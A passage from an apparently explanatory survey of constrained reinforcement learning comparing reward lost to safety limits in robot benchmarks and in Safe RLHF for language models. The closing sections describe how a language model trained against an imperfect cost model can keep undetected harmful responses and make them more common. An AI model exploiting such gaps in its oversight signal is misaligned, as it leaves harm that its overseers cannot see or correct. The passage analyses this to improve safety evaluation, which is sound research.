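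Once a HalfCheetah agent mostly respects the speed limit, eliminating the remaining violations reduces its reward only slightly. The unconstrained agent earned about 8.7 per step, and good agents within the limit earn about 2.9. Exceeding the limit for the 25 permitted steps would therefore add at most about 145 to a total of 2,900, or 5%. A separate test, which varied how heavily violations were penalised, fits this estimate. Cutting the cost from 975 to 2.2 lowered the reward from 8,797 to 2,918, and cutting it further to 0.3 lowered the reward by only another 5%.

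The expected-cost version exceeded its limit of 25 on six of the eight tasks. On CarButton, where a wheeled robot has to press the right button among obstacles, it lost 98% of the reward and was still over the limit. The survival version kept 60% of the reward there but incurred more cost than the unconstrained agent. Longer training did not help much. After ten million steps, the method of Belouadah and colleagues met the limit on CarButton with a reward of 0.7. Current methods therefore have to give up nearly all the reward to be safe on this task. But a careful human driver could presumably reach the button without hitting anything, so the loss is probably due more to the algorithms than to the task.

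Milosevic and colleagues provide direct evidence that some of these losses are failures of learning. On PointGoal, they tested a second base algorithm with a fixed weight on violations. With a weight of 0.005, the agent got a reward of 26.9 and a cost of 46. With a weight of 0.05, the reward fell to about zero and the cost to 23. With a weight of 0.5, the reward stayed at about zero but the cost rose to 69, so the agent lost its reward and also hit more hazards than it did with the lowest weight. When they raised the weight gradually and trained for three million steps, the same algorithm got a reward of 18.1 and a cost of 23.

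On Humanoid, the safety constraint appears not to reduce reward, but only because the unconstrained agent had not learned to run fast enough to break the speed limit after one million steps. The RacecarCircle result is similar, since all three versions of MPO had barely learned the task.

Training time can affect reward as much as the safety objective does. On Ant, constrained policy optimisation earned a reward of 1,522 at a cost of 20 in the one-million-step experiment, and 3,056 at almost the same cost in the ten-million-step experiment by Belouadah and colleagues. The two groups may have used different software and settings, but someone who saw only the first result would badly overestimate how much reward is lost to safety.

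The choice of algorithm matters too. In the longer experiment, several methods met the limit on Ant, with rewards between 1,729 and 3,232. Belouadah and colleagues also measured what happens to reward while an agent recovers from a violation. With their method, the reward after recovery was between 91% and 101% of the reward before it, depending on the task. Near the limit, a small correction is therefore often almost free. (They did not train an unconstrained agent, so their results cannot show what the limit itself costs.)

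In one group of experiments, safety limits seem to have helped. Milosevic and colleagues simulated walking humans with up to 90 muscles and rewarded them for using little effort. The walkers used less effort with limits on speed, footstep force and joint strain than with a limit on speed alone. The researchers suggest that the extra limits steered training towards a better gait. They also trained one walker for survival alone. It survived no better (68% against 69%) and violated the limits by more per step. These results are tentative, with only three training runs each, but they make sense because a gait that strains the joints also tends to waste energy.

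### Training for no harm at all

A limit of zero reduces reward more in the harder navigation tasks. Wagner and colleagues gave ten existing algorithms this limit and compared them with their own, SB-TRPO, after 20 million steps. These results are for the hardest version of PointGoal and omit some of the algorithms.

| Algorithm | Reward | Cost | Episodes without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 7.2 | 110 | 15% |
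| FOCOPS | 6.5 | 88 | 34% |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 2.8 | 42 | 47% |
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 68% |
| TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 0.1 | 17 | 79% |
| Constrained policy optimisation | −1.5 | 9.3 | 86% |
| C-TRPO | −2.5 | 8.7 | 88% |

The two safest agents earned negative reward. In videos of a similar task, in which a car has to reach a goal, such agents stay safe by keeping away from the area that contains both the hazards and the goal, which is no safer than leaving the robot switched off.

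The SB-TRPO row also shows that a policy can meet the usual cost limit of 25 and still commit frequent violations. Its average cost was 18, yet about a third of the episodes contained a violation, and those episodes had an average cost of 56.

SB-TRPO has a setting that determines how much of each update goes towards reducing cost, so the trade-off between safety and reward can be measured within one algorithm. In a version with a learned value estimate, raising this setting from 0.75 to 0.8 increased the share of PointGoal episodes without violations from 51% to 69%, while the "safe reward", which counts every episode with a violation as zero, fell from 5.0 to 1.7.

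Safe reward is a convenient score, but it penalises a violation much as the standard objective penalises the failure of the two-mode machine. The agent loses only its reward for that episode, however much harm it causes. A violation can even raise the score when the agent's reward is negative, because that reward is replaced with zero.

The paper's claim that a limit of 15 instead of zero brings little extra reward on easier tasks is too strong for the task of driving in circles. There, the safe reward of constrained policy optimisation rose from 0.96 to 8.3, even though only 54% of its episodes were clean at the higher limit. In those clean episodes it earned about 15, compared with about 1 at a limit of zero. C-TRPO improved even more. On the swimming task, hardly any episodes were clean at a limit of 15, so the safe reward was close to zero by definition, and we can't tell from it what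 the agents earned.

On some tasks, an agent can avoid all safety violations and still earn a good reward. On Hopper, constrained policy optimisation had no violations and earned 880, slightly more than SB-TRPO. CUP earned 1,400, but only 72% of its episodes were free of violations. This study also had no unconstrained agent for comparison, so the total reward lost by avoiding all violations is unknown.

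### The price of protecting against bad runs

Tangri and Calliess did include an unconstrained agent, and they set a 2% limit on the probability of exceeding a cost limit. Besides the two tail-based methods described earlier, they tested constrained policy optimisation with a cost of 1 for any run over the limit, so that the expected cost equalled the probability of exceeding it. On the icy grid, this method cut that probability from 30.8% to 4.1% and lost only 4% of the unconstrained agent's reward. The CVaR limit halved the remaining risk and lost another 3% of the reward. The Cantelli limit lost a further 26% but reduced the risk by only 0.4 percentage points more. Much of this last loss comes from the Cantelli bound being cautious, and in most training runs the agent was even more cautious than the bound required. When Tangri and Calliess varied the permitted probability, the actual rate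 was between a quarter and a half of what they allowed.

On the other two tasks, every form of safety greatly reduced reward. The walking robot lost 85% of its reward even when the limit was on the probability itself, and it still missed that limit, with a probability of 3.0%. The cost in this task is the energy the robot uses, so the robot has to move less to reduce it. In the task of reaching targets among hazards, the same method lost 82% of the reward and exceeded the cost limit in 6% of runs.

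Accounting for bad runs doesn't always lower the reward. In *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026) limited the CVaR of cost to 25 and compared their method with several other constrained methods, most of which limit expected cost.

| Task and method | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ant: their CVaR method | 3,104 | 3.6 |
| Ant: expected-cost method with the same type of base algorithm | 1,707 | 13.7 |
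| HalfCheetah: their CVaR method | 2,828 | 0.0 |
| HalfCheetah: expected-cost method with the same type of base algorithm | 2,777 | 7.2 |

The CVaR method had more reward and less cost. However, it also estimates reward differently, by adding noise to the training of several networks and averaging their predictions, so CVaR may not be the cause of the higher reward.

Comparisons between papers are even less reliable, and a difference of 10% or 20% between their numbers means very little. Keswani and colleagues and Milosevic and colleagues both tested WCSAC, an older tail-based method, on Ant with a limit of 25. Its reward was 2,846 in one paper and −2,301 in the other. Tasks with the same name can also differ. Wagner and colleagues' "PointGoal" is the hardest level, while Tangri and Calliess's is an easier level rebuilt in different software, so their rewards are on different scales.

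### Discounted limits and undiscounted scores

Belouadah and colleagues define their limit in terms of discounted cost, with a discount factor of 0.99, but report the undiscounted cost of each episode. Many other papers do the same. If an agent has the same chance of a violation at every step, its undiscounted cost over 1,000 steps is about ten times its discounted cost. Taken literally, a discounted limit of 25 would permit an undiscounted cost of about 250.

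A limit of 25 on discounted cost would be nearly meaningless in navigation. Milosevic and colleagues calculated the discounted cost of agents trained with no safety objective. In the four navigation tasks it ranged from 1.4 to 10.6, so all of these agents would have met the limit.

The training software does not seem to apply the definition literally. On five of nine tasks, the agents of Belouadah and colleagues settled at an undiscounted cost between 23.4 and 24.5, just below the limit of 25, as we would expect if the algorithm adjusts its Lagrange multiplier according to the undiscounted cost. It is therefore fair to compare the reported costs with 25.

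Discounting still affects which actions the agent learns to avoid, because the networks that estimate future cost use the discount factor of 0.99. Harm that occurs 500 steps after an action counts less than 1% as much as immediate harm. If a task contained much delayed harm, the multiplier would rise in response to the total, but the agent would mostly become more cautious about immediate harm and could lose reward without preventing the delayed harm. The benchmark rarely reveals this problem because it records a cost as soon as the agent touches a hazard.

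With a cost limit of zero, the discounted and undiscounted constraints permit the same policies. They differ for agents that exceed the limit, as most of the agents Wagner and colleagues tested did. Moving a violation from step 100 to step 800 reduces its discounted cost by a factor of more than 1,000 but leaves the reported cost unchanged. Tangri and Calliess avoided this mismatch by not discounting cost.

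Reported rewards are usually undiscounted too, which can change how much reward an agent appears to give up for safety. The two-mode machine earns an average of 632 over 1,000 steps in fast mode, because it often fails early, and 900 in careful mode. An agent trained at γ = 0.99 would choose fast mode, but a researcher who compared the modes by total reward would conclude that safety raises reward by 42%.

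### Helpful and harmless language models

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to write responses that score well. If people judge helpfulness and harm in the same comparison, the reward model has to combine them into one score.

In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai, Pan and colleagues separated helpfulness from harmlessness. Annotators judged which response was more helpful and, independently, which was less harmful, and also labelled each response as safe or unsafe. One model learned a reward for helpfulness, and another learned a cost that was positive for harmful responses and negative for harmless ones. The researchers then trained the language model to maximise expected reward subject to a limit on expected cost, using a Lagrange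 multiplier that weighted cost against reward.

Discounting matters little here because both models score the finished response. Developers usually set γ to 1 within a response. A value of 0.99 would give a harmful response of 300 tokens (word fragments) only 5% of the weight of a very short one, so the model could reduce its discounted cost by writing more.

Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a small model that could already follow instructions, in three rounds. Human judges found that the share of harmful responses to the test prompts fell from 53% to about 2.5%, and they also rated the final model as more helpful. A model can therefore improve in both respects at once, but training for safety may still have made this one less helpful than it could have been. Alpaca had not been trained on human preferences before, so the new reward model would probably have made it more helpful anyway.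 To measure any loss of helpfulness, we would have to compare the final model with one trained equally long for helpfulness alone.

Their tests with a fixed penalty for harm come closer to such a comparison. A low penalty made the model more helpful but less safe, and a high one did the opposite. The adjustable multiplier gave a better balance, so at least part of the apparent conflict between helpfulness and safety came from a badly chosen penalty.

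The limit on expected cost is weaker here than in robot control, because costs can be negative. Suppose 90% of a model's responses are harmless, with a cost of −2 each, and 10% are harmful, with a cost of 10 each. The average cost is −0.8, which meets a limit of zero. If costs cannot be negative, a limit on the average restricts how often severe harm can happen, but negative costs allow very harmless responses to offset any number of harmful ones.

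*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different weakness: the average cost in a sample may be lower than the true average. Its method trains the model under a deliberately tightened limit, then tests it on separate data and accepts it only if an upper confidence bound on its average cost is within the limit. The paper applies this method to three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters and reports that it can improve both helpfulness and harmlessness compared with earlier methods.

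The model in the example would easily pass such a test, even though one in ten of its responses is harmful. Its costs have a standard deviation of 3.6, so with 1,000 test responses the 95% upper bound on its average cost is about −0.8 + 1.645 × 3.6/√1,000 = −0.61. We can therefore be very confident that the average is below zero.

Comparing the whole distribution of harm with that of a reference model would catch this. Under first-order stochastic dominance, the new model's cost C must satisfy

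P(C > x) ≤ P(C_ref > x) for every x,

where C_ref is the reference model's cost. In other words, the new model must not exceed any level of harm more often than the reference model does. If the reference model gives a response with a cost of 10 in only 1% of cases, the model in the example fails, whatever its average. Harmless responses can no longer compensate for harmful ones.

But how strict the requirement is depends on how safe the reference model is. With the original Alpaca as the reference, a model that gives harmful responses 50% of the time could pass. If the reference model never produced a certain kind of severe harm in the test data, the developer would need a very large sample to confirm that the new model produces it no more often.

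### Rare events, delays and mistaken cost models

Ten million training steps amount to about 10,000 episodes of 1,000 steps. If a catastrophe happens in one episode out of 100,000, the agent has only a 9.5% chance of encountering one during training. If it never does, it learns nothing about the danger, and its measured reward shows no loss from avoiding it. Tests can also miss rare catastrophes. Constrained policy optimisation had no violations on Hopper, but Wagner and colleagues calculated their scores from the latest 50 episodes of each of five training runs. Even 250 episodes without a violation rule out only violation rates above about 1.2%, at 95% confidence.

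Language-model tests cover more varied situations, but a few thousand prompts are too few to estimate a rate as low as one disastrous response in a million. Writing hostile prompts is a good way to find such responses, but it does not show how often they occur in ordinary use.

Neither setting includes delayed harm. The simulator penalises a robot for a collision when it happens, and each episode ends after 1,000 steps at most. A cost model scores a response as soon as it is complete, before the user has acted on it. If a response contains plausible but dangerous medical advice, the injury may come weeks later, and the training process doesn't link it to the response unless an annotator recognised the danger.

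The cost signal is also more reliable in simulation. Safety Gymnasium records exactly when a robot touches a hazard. A language model's cost is estimated by another neural network, the cost model, which can be wrong, and its errors matter more after training. Suppose 5% of a language model's responses are harmful and the cost model detects 95% of these. If training removes all the detected responses, about one response in 400 is still harmful, but the measured harm is zero. If the remaining harmful responses also score well for helpfulness, further training will make them more common.

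A confidence bound does not correct errors in the cost model, because it only accounts for the limited size of the sample. If the cost model scores responses 1 point too low on average, the model with a measured average of −0.8 has a true average of 0.2, and testing more responses will not reveal the error. Dai and colleagues reduced the problem by collecting new human judgments and updating the cost model between rounds, and by having people assess the final responses. This works if people can recognise the harm in a response and they see enough of the responses that the cost model gets wrong.
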